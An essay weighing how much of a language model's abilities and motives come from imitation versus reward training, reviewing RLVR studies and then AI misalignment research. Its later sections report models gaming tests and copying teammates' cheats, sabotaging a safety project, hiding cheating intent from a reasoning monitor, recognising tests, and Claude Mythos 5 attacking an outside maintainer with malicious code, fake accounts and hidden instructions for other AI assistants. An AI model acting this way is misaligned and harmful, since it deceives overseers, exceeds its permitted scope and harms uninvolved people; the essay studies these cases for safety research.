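Measuring a gain in bits also doesn't show how much it matters to users. A model that finds a proof once in a thousand tries is not much use to someone who can't check a thousand proofs. The 8.2 bits from post-training raise its success rate to three in ten. Small improvements matter even more in long tasks. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time will finish the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, a gain of 0.14 bits per step, it will finish 37% of the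 time.

Bits of ability also don't measure motives. Eight bits are enough to pick one pattern of behaviour out of about 250, which could include both honest and dishonest ways of getting a reward. So even if Byrnes is right about where the ability comes from, the small part from reward could greatly affect what the model tries to do.

The calculation also assumes that the pretrained model could already write the proof 0.1% of the time, and that reward only made this more frequent. Researchers have tested that assumption on real models.

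### Looking for the ability in the untrained model

Byrnes cites three experiments from 2025. In the best known, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many tries at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. Given enough tries, the base model (the pretrained model before reinforcement learning) should catch up if reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more frequent, but not if it taught the model to solve new kinds of problem. With Byrnes's numbers, the base model would need about 357 tries to match one try by the finished model.

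Yue and colleagues compared several Qwen and Llama base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained with RLVR. On six sets of maths problems, the RLVR versions did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems when both had 128 tries. Tests on programming and on maths with pictures gave similar results. In one training run, success on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell.

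A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On one set of school maths problems, the base model got the right answer to 25 of the hardest, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them. They also found that the base model would have been quite likely to write the answers the RLVR models gave. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that he wasn't sure how far to trust the paper's numbers, but he cited it in support of his view in 2026.

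*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tried to get the benefits of reinforcement learning without further training. If RLVR only makes a model's likely answers more likely, a program should be able to do the same directly. Karan and Du raised the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. There are too many possible answers to compute this exactly, so their program approximates it. It writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after that, and chooses which version to keep mainly by comparing their probabilities under the base model. It then extends the answer and repeats the process. The program uses no reward and never checks whether an answer is correct.

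On a set of 500 competition maths problems, this sampling method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for reinforcement learning. It took almost nine times as many tokens per answer. On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning had not covered, the sampling method scored slightly higher than the trained model (57.3% compared with 53.7%).

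Part of the comparison is weak. Reinforcement learning on maths lowered the programming score of a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the method had only a low score to beat there. In a later test on harder problems, from the AIME maths competition, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that the method did not consistently recover the gains from reinforcement learning in a newer 4-billion-parameter model.

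Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a trained model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each type, they found a pattern that, when added to the base model's activity, would push it towards that kind of step. The base model then wrote the answers. Wherever the two models would have chosen different tokens, the trained model's activity determined which pattern to add.

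For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, this hybrid recovered about 76% of the difference in maths scores between the base and trained models. The researchers intervened on only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. When they replaced the patterns with random ones, the hybrid did worse than the base model. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has.

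Venhoff and colleagues got a very different result for models that had learned by distillation, which means copying the written reasoning of a stronger model. The hybrid recovered only 11% of the difference, and they think distillation taught those models new kinds of reasoning. Yue and colleagues had also found that a distilled model solved problems its base model could not solve even with many tries. Distillation is still imitation, though of another AI, so these results don't contradict Byrnes's claim about imitative learning.

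For QwQ-32B, which learned first from examples of reasoning and then from reinforcement learning, the figure was about 20%. Current frontier models also go through several kinds of training, so the 20% is probably more relevant to them than the 76%. Venhoff and colleagues add that the low figures could partly reflect the limits of their method, and that their categories suit maths better than other subjects.

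Two studies from autumn 2026 mostly agree with this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. Much of the apparent gain from short training came from better answer formatting, but another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when marking ignored most formatting mistakes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changed which answers the model gave but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors much the same.

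### Abilities the base model did not show

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) also points out that a model that never succeeds learns nothing from RLVR. Reinforcement learning can also never reach an answer to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero, as some researchers argue, but this rules out little because language models normally give every possible text some tiny probability. The practical question is how training could find a solution that the model would produce once in a trillion tries.

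One way is to work up from easier problems. Suppose a puzzle takes six moves and the model has a 1% chance of getting each move right. Its chance of solving the whole puzzle is 10⁻¹², so it would practically never earn a reward. If the developers start with one-move puzzles, it will succeed about once in a hundred tries, which is enough to learn from. Once it gets single moves right 90% of the time, they can give it two-move puzzles, then three, up to six. At 90% per move, it will solve the six-move puzzle 53% of the time. Reward has then supplied about 39 bits, almost five times as many as in Byrnes's example, and the model can solve a puzzle that the base model would not have solved in any realistic number of tries.

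In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), researchers tested a 4-billion-parameter model on a family of programming puzzles they had invented, which were unlike anything it was likely to have seen. The model could not completely solve any of the test puzzles, even with 128 tries at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. An earlier project, ProRL, also found that very long training let models solve some puzzles they had been bad at. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of this research, ProRL's gains continued on some difficult tasks and levelled off on others.

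People reading the results of Yue and colleagues have also overlooked that a base model can score higher overall even if the trained model has learned to do some new things. Reinforcement learning on problems a model can already solve makes its answers more alike, which lowers its score over many tries. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that this loss can hide real gains elsewhere. Some problems that the base model had failed to solve became solvable during training. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight tries, its score over 256 tries rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

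A model's training before reinforcement learning seems to explain much of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial tasks so that the researchers knew exactly what pretraining had covered. With 128 tries per problem, reinforcement learning gave real gains only if pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues tested ordinary maths and programming, which fail the first condition because they are so common in pretraining data. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved results with 32 tries per problem when it started directly from a pretrained model, but not in one example where the model had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions.

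The model also needs the right components. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills in new ways if it had already learned each skill separately. The trained model stayed ahead of the version without reinforcement learning even when each had 512 tries. When the model had only memorised examples of the combined task, the version without reinforcement learning caught up within 32 tries. But *Primitives and Paths* (2026), which tested three small models, found that some could do every part of a task and still not learn to combine the parts from reward. It argues that nobody can say whether reinforcement learning adds ability without first saying what the base model can do.

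This evidence undermines the strong version of Byrnes's claim, that reward only selects from what pretraining provides. It fits a weaker version quite well. In these experiments, reward builds new abilities out of skills that mostly came from imitation, and it works best when people arrange the problems in a helpful order. The models are small and the tasks narrow, so it would be risky to use any of these studies to estimate what percentage of a frontier model's ability comes from imitation.

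### How much computing power goes to reinforcement learning

When Byrnes made his estimate, reinforcement learning was still a small part of the cost of training. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, described the laboratories' spending on it as generally small compared with pretraining. Seven months later, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in the same firm's *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling it up and that doing so had produced major gains in ability. A reader of Byrnes's 2026 essay similarly objected that papers from before the increase may not stay relevant for long, since the share of reinforcement learning keeps growing.

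Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied. The post's broader claim that the same is now true across the frontier laboratories is much less certain, because most of them don't publish the figures.

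Even an equal split would not mean that reward supplied half the ability. Pretraining corrects the model on every token of text. In RLVR, a model may generate thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether the answer was right, which carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds once in a thousand tries, the average attempt yields about 0.01 bits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers moved from scaling up pretraining to doing large amounts of this less efficient training.

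The abilities that reinforcement learning does add may be hard to get any other way. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, accepts that for tasks a model can already do, giving it more time to think is often cheaper than training it further. But the group argues that more reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that no amount of thinking time would have, and warns that there is little public data on how the gains grow with scale. If Byrnes's 99% means that imitating people explains nearly everything useful that late 2026 models do, it therefore looks too high. It could still be about right as a count of bits.

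### Whether a predictor of people resembles one

Byrnes cares about imitation partly because he thinks it makes current language models safer. People who are nice usually aren't hiding a plan to betray everyone, so a system that copies nice people usually won't be either. The AI theorists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter make a more formal case for this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They start from the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that took over the world and caused human extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Training a system to imitate people pushes it away from such behaviour, and they expect more advanced imitators to imitate people better.

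Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a system can predict people without being much like them. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and would have to factorise it to predict the primes. Similarly, someone may spend an hour writing a few lines of verse that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation for each token. Predicting text can therefore be harder than writing it, and Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if a model trained to predict text ended up thinking as humans do.

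He compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their mistakes. She can play that person perfectly, mistakes included, without being prone to the mistakes herself. By the same reasoning, a model could write like a kind person without being kind.

Several readers accepted Yudkowsky's claim that text prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but not the rest of his argument. One pointed out that his title is about what the models are, while his argument is about the task they are trained on. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar distinction. It argues that people also predict what they will sense next, and that this doesn't settle what their minds are like at other levels.

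Byrnes thinks it is misleading to compare a language model to an actress. An actress forms an expectation about her character and then decides, for reasons of her own, to act on it. A pretrained model has no second step, because its prediction is its action. He still thinks language models differ from people. They can respond to unfamiliar situations in ways no person would, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats, and much of what they learn from is fiction or raw data.

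His reply weakens the idea of a hidden actress with her own motives, but it doesn't show that the network arrives at its predictions in a human way. Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence that it sometimes can't, since no person could predict those primes. But an unusual way of factorising numbers is not a motive, so anyone who claims that strange reasoning is dangerous also needs an argument that it would serve some goal of the model's own.

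Cohen and Hutter examine one such argument, which they also trace to Yudkowsky. The argument is that a model must contain a planner to imitate people who make plans, and that this planner might find that taking control of humanity is the best way to achieve its ends. They answer that the model only needs to plan as people do, which is fairly well and a bit lazily. They add that the network can work out a plan without carrying it out. For example, part of it could work out which emails someone would send to get computers manufactured without sending them.

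Cohen and Hutter's defence covers systems that learn only by imitation, and none of the leading models of late 2026 learn that way. They say it doesn't extend to reinforcement learners. A reinforcement learner might understand perfectly well what people want, but it would still choose its actions for the reward.

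## How reward training changes a language model's motives

Byrnes thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made chatbots more agreeable without making them more dangerous, but that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is making them more ruthless.

### A gentle thumb on the scale

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that RLHF only puts "a gentle thumb on the scale", favouring the more helpful patterns of behaviour that a pretrained model already has over the less helpful ones. In a brain-like AGI, reward would have to build all the behaviour from scratch. This is his answer to an imagined critic who says that brain-like AGI can't be so different from language models, since both have reward functions.

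The KL penalty gives this a precise form. Suppose engineers train a model to maximise

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is the trained model's probability, and E[r] is the average reward of the trained model's answers. The KL term is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over those answers. It is zero if training changes nothing. The best possible trained model is

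π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, call the solution π* and rearrange it to get r = β ln(π*/π₀) + β ln Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*). Training can't change the first term, and a KL term is never negative, so the model does best when π equals π*.

Suppose one behaviour earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of the rewarded behaviour by e⁵, or about 148. A starting probability of 1% rises to about 60%. A starting probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ rises only to about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is still too low for anyone to see the behaviour in practice.

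The engineers could make reward stronger by lowering β. Raising the 10⁻⁵⁰ behaviour to 50% would take a β of about 0.009. But a difference of 0.1 in reward would then multiply a behaviour's weight by 100,000, and the reward model's errors are often 0.1 or more. OpenAI researchers saw a mild version of this problem in 2020, when they trained a model to summarise text using penalties of different sizes. As they weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries less once the model had moved too far from its original behaviour. The reward model gave high scores to summaries with tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

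An agent that starts by moving at random can't learn under a penalty like this. If the household robot picks each move at random from four options, its chance of making one particular trip of 83 moves is about 10⁻⁵⁰. The robot can learn the trip because no penalty keeps it close to its random starting behavior, and because the charger's value spreads backwards one place at a time, so it never has to find the whole route by chance.

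Byrnes argues that with too weak a penalty, a language model gets worse and may just print "bean" over and over, which is harmless. But he expects a brain-like AGI to gain its abilities through strong reinforcement learning, so a badly chosen reward would produce a capable agent with strange goals. For the same reason, he doubts that engineers could align such an AGI by reusing the RLHF approach of training a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour. He thinks this approach works in language models because they optimise against the classifier only mildly.

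The formula describes an ideal that real training doesn't reach, since a model learns only from the answers it produces during training. Developers can also leave the penalty out, and RLVR may optimize for reward much more strongly than RLHF does. More importantly, the formula covers only the prompts used in training. All of a model's answers come from the same weights, so rewarding one kind of answer may change the model's behaviour in very different situations.

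### Bits of ability and bits of motive

Even a weak influence can determine a model's motives, because selecting among motives it already has takes far fewer bits of information than building an ability.

A pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of a careful engineer, a flatterer, a contractor who fakes test results, or a fictional robot plotting against its makers. All four might write equally good code. If they start out equally likely, picking one takes two bits of information. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.2, a reward advantage of 0.6 over the other three would raise one character's share from 25% to 87%.

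Reward training can't easily make a model act like a character that never appears in its training text. The traits of characters in text also tend to occur together. For example, a character who fakes test results is also more likely to lie to the boss about it. Training that rewards one of these traits may therefore also produce the others.

### Byrnes's three stages

Byrnes himself thinks a small amount of reward training could do serious damage to a model's motives. He divides a model's behaviour into three kinds. Some of it is sincerely nice, some is nice only until there is a good opportunity to betray people, and some is incoherent or bad-tempered. His diagram has no numbers, but the KL formula can supply an example:

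| Stage | Sincerely nice | Feigned niceness | Incoherent or grumpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 60% | 3% | 37% |
| After RLHF | 95% | 5% | under 1% |
| After RLVR | 50% | 50% | under 1% |

Pretraining leaves much more sincere niceness than feigned niceness, because the people it copies are also usually sincere when they are nice. RLHF then rewards nice answers. A rater comparing two polite answers can't tell which one comes from a schemer, so both kinds earn the same reward and training multiplies both by the same amount. Incoherent behaviour nearly disappears, but the ratio of sincere to feigned niceness stays at 20 to 1. Byrnes thinks Claude was roughly in this state before RLVR, and he agrees with most alignment researchers that it was not secretly a schemer.

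RLVR rewards success by any means. In the example, ruthless behaviour has a reward advantage of 0.6 because it sometimes passes checks that honest work fails. This advantage multiplies its weight by 20, making it as common as honest behaviour. In 2025, Byrnes relied partly on this general argument and partly on reports from heavy users that the new reasoning models lied and cheated much more than the previous generation.

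The result depends on how much ruthlessness helps. If every task has an honest solution and the checks catch every cheat, ruthlessness doesn't help and the ratio stays the same. Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate, in which developers make the model more competent but worsen the ratio. He notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted to using faulty training environments in which models succeeded by cheating, and he expects them to fix many of these. He doesn't know if developers can ever avoid worsening the ratio entirely, because an AI could probably do better at any task by secretly sending out a copy of itself to gather resources.

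His account of RLHF also assumes that training on conversations can't separate sincere from feigned niceness, which is true when both produce identical answers. Developers can try to create situations in which the answers differ, but the model may learn to recognise these tests, a problem Byrnes raises about behaviourist rewards.

### When cheating on code leads to worse behaviour

"Reward hacking" is another name for specification gaming, such as passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it. Byrnes complains that people now also use the term for lying and cheating unrelated to a reward function. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the original sense in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025.

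Anthropic researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were open to those cheats. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests, cooperating with malicious people and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers gave it work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time, though nobody had rewarded it for sabotage.

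The researchers then repeated the training with a line added to the prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. A blog post, *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), quotes the researchers' explanation that the model learned in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding cheating encourages the other conduct too. If the prompt permits cheating, cheating no longer suggests a bad character. The blogger rejects this fix because it depends on the wording of a prompt.

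The result is still good evidence about motives, even if that verdict on the remedy is right. Both versions of the model had the same pretraining and learned the same cheats from the same reward, yet one line of text accounted for most of the difference in how they behaved elsewhere.

It also suggests that Byrnes's three-stage model leaves out a cause of bad behaviour. In his account, RLVR makes a model worse because ruthless behaviour succeeds more often. Here the sabotage earned no reward and seems to have come from an association in the pretraining text. The researchers also found signs that earlier papers about misaligned AI had influenced some of the model's behaviour. Because imitation also teaches a model how villains behave, it is a less reliable source of niceness than he implies.

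MacDiarmid and colleagues chose the tasks and taught the cheats deliberately, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong. But the effect also occurs outside Anthropic's systems. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced part of it at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They released their code and some of the trained models.

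### The same model alone and in a team

A model's motives also depend on its situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that only a forbidden cheat could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. Vaid did no new reward training and never changed the models' weights, so the experiments show how finished models behave.

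Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' code that marked each piece as accepted or rejected. 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. By the measure used for Byrnes's proof example, that is a change of about 4.6 bits, nearly as much as he attributes to all of RLVR.

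In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents when it was left out.

Vaid compares this with research on social norms, which finds that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. Language models could have picked up the same tendency from human text, or from training to please human evaluators. Vaid also measured internal activity associated with being told that cheating is allowed, using an open model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission, a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35.

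A simpler explanation for some of the copying is that the record showed agents a method that worked. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. The experiments with different labels suggest that approval also matters. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

The agents seem more like new employees who find out that everyone in the office falsifies the figures than like schemers waiting for an opportunity. A warning from an honest teammate reduced the cheating, though most agents still cheated if the record already contained an accepted cheat. How far the habit carried over to new problems depended on the setting. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those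 who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

Something similar happened by accident at Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. An agent working on mathematical proofs found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added each accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The agents had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

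A pie chart like Byrnes's shows the amount of ruthlessness as a fixed property of a model. In Vaid's experiments, it depended mostly on the combination of the model and its surroundings. Models still differed, however. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In the most serious of these cases so far, in July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" security test, which required it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

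In the worst run, the model attacked a programmer who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the programmer's public software project, created fake accounts to press for the code's acceptance, and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated "persona". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explained the attack. The researchers went back to just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to include as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated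 person. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would hurt anyone.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 edits. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

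Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such a file too. It sometimes argued that the exercise must have a solution and that no other route was open, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Every bad argument favoured carrying on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

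Anthropic had found much the same in September 2026, when it examined four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

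This resembles Byrnes's description of RLVR, since the model pursued success with little regard for anyone in the way. It is weaker evidence that feigned niceness grows, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the model to hide its actions. However, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and its reasoning would have persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors that nothing real was at stake. Still, a model that convinces itself its victims are fictional differs from one that knows they are real and waits for an opportunity to act. The first does not clearly fit any of Byrnes's three kinds of behaviour.

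Reward training could plausibly have caused this biased reasoning, but nobody has shown that it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, though they call their evidence indirect. Anthropic looked through its training data and found no single root cause. It found biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise as training went on, as it should have if reward had been steadily strengthening the habit.

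### Why newer models attacked less

AISI also wanted to know whether Mythos 5 was unusual, so it built 100 simulated security exercises and ran each several times with eight models. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
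|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Models can have low attack rates for different reasons. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it ran into difficulties, and OpenAI's more capable models then behaved worse. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5 and gave better reasons for stopping. Their fall from 60% to almost nothing within a few months would be surprising if more reward training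 always made models more ruthless.

The newer models may have behaved better because they knew they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Byrnes's theory predicts this ambiguity, since a model that has learned to avoid getting caught would also behave well in a test it recognised.

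The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulation of the Python incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. When AISI replayed its original incident, Opus 5.5 was the only model in the main comparison that never continued the attack.

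Better training environments probably explain some of the change. Anthropic tested this by adding more reinforcement learning environments designed to teach aligned behaviour, which reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not covered. The company thinks that such changes, together with updates to its other environments, account for the decline across its models. It hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to tell how much of the decline they explain, but its experiment changed the training itself, so it is better evidence than a comparison of finished models.

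There is less evidence for character training, which trains a model towards a description of how it should be, such as Claude's constitution. Anthropic was already training its models towards written principles before Mythos 5, which behaved worse than the models before and after it. So character training alone can't explain the pattern, though a better version might have helped. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain why Opus 5.5 refused to cheat. But he also cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

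Character training could fall short if it carries over to conversation better than to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this may have happened with Mythos 5's alignment training. The model often recognised, when asked, that an attack would do harm, but carried it out when working on the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same division in a model given ordinary RLHF on chat-like prompts, which behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent.

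### What developers already do with reward

Anthropic has started to treat its training rewards as a safety problem in their own right. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. Most of the training has since resumed, but some environments still await manual review.

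The company modified the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues that demonstrates this risk. They used a monitor that detected cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained heavily on it, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to cheat. This result shows that Byrnes's argument about punishing lies applies to an existing language model.

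Reward design already makes a practical difference to language models, probably a large one. Developers can change a model's behavior by repairing a faulty test, telling the model that an exploit is allowed, or rewarding restraint in the same long tasks where they reward success. These methods are much cruder than the drives Byrnes wants to write, and they work on a system that has already learned from text what honest and dishonest people are like. Anyone trying to use reward to give a language model something like compassion would be starting from such a system, and would have to find out which parts of Byrnes's design still apply to it.

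## Which parts of the approach could be used on language models

Byrnes designed his method for an agent that starts with no habits and gets all its desires from reward. No leading language model starts that way. But the method depends on several conditions, and a system that fails one may still meet another, so parts of the design might still be usable.

### Checking a language model against the conditions

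| What the method needs | A leading language model of late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward builds most of the behaviour | Imitation supplies most of it, and reward selects from it and adds to it | No, though reward now does more than it did |
| The designers write the reward | Developers write the automatic checks and tell raters what to look for | Mostly |
| A separate value function learns from the reward | Some training methods use a critic, but it doesn't choose the model's plans | No |
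| The reward can depend on thoughts | Researchers can read some internal states and train on what they find | Partly |
| Learning continues during use | The weights normally stay fixed, though the model can use what is in its context | Only within a task |

Developers have more control over the reward in RLVR, where they write the test that outputs must pass, than in RLHF, where the reward model can learn to reward traits that nobody intended.

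The biggest obstacle is that language models have no separate value function. Byrnes's essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) describes human desires as a function that assigns a score to each thought. Beliefs are in a different part of the brain and change differently, so a person can expect rain without wanting it. A language model uses one set of weights for both, so a training step meant to change what the model favours may also change how it represents the world. Byrnes calls this a huge difference between language models and brains.

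A language model therefore fails his rough test. It comes closest to meeting the two conditions about the reward itself, and that is where researchers have tried to borrow from human drives.

### Three views of what carries over

Byrnes intends this work for brain-like AGI, not language models. He once told a researcher that he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus if he expected language models with RLHF to grow into AGI, as he assumed the researcher did. When a reader asked whether today's helpful, docile chatbots showed that developers knew how to make AGI docile, he answered that the chatbots were irrelevant because brain-like AGI would work too differently.

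The researcher he was writing to didn't accept the division and expected AGI to have a language model at its centre, as part of a general world model, with reinforcement learning on top. The reward could then draw on concepts the language model already had. Such a system would get its knowledge from text and many of its goals from reward, and Byrnes's work might apply to it better than to a chatbot.

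Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, is more optimistic about existing methods. He works on shard theory, which studies how people form values and how developers might guide a similar process in AI. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he argues that people form values through a process that is not very complicated and relies on principles close to those of deep learning. Both brains and chatbots learn most of their world model through prediction, and a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning directs it. The engineers who developed this combination mostly weren't trying to copy the brain. Pope takes this as a sign that few learning methods work well, and that evolution and AI research converged on similar ones. Training on human text should make the resulting models even more humanlike.

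Pope uses ice cream to illustrate how values form. Yudkowsky cites it as an example of training that went wrong, since evolution never selected for wanting ice cream. In Pope's account, evolution built circuits that reward people for eating sugar, salt and fat. When someone eats ice cream, the circuits fire, and the person becomes more inclined to look for it in future. Without the reward at the moment of eating, the craving would never form. His lesson for AI is not to reward a system for bad actions, though he grants that this isn't easy, especially when the reward function is itself a trained network.

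Byrnes could agree with nearly all of this, since it resembles his own account of how drives turn into desires. The main point in dispute is his claim that prediction produces behaviour in a pretrained model but only knowledge in a brain. If he is right, the same mixture of prediction and reward could have very different results in the two systems. Another researcher suggested to Byrnes that much of human morality comes from culture, which people's world models absorb from outside. Byrnes replied that language models absorb culture this way, but that people absorb it because their drives make them want to.

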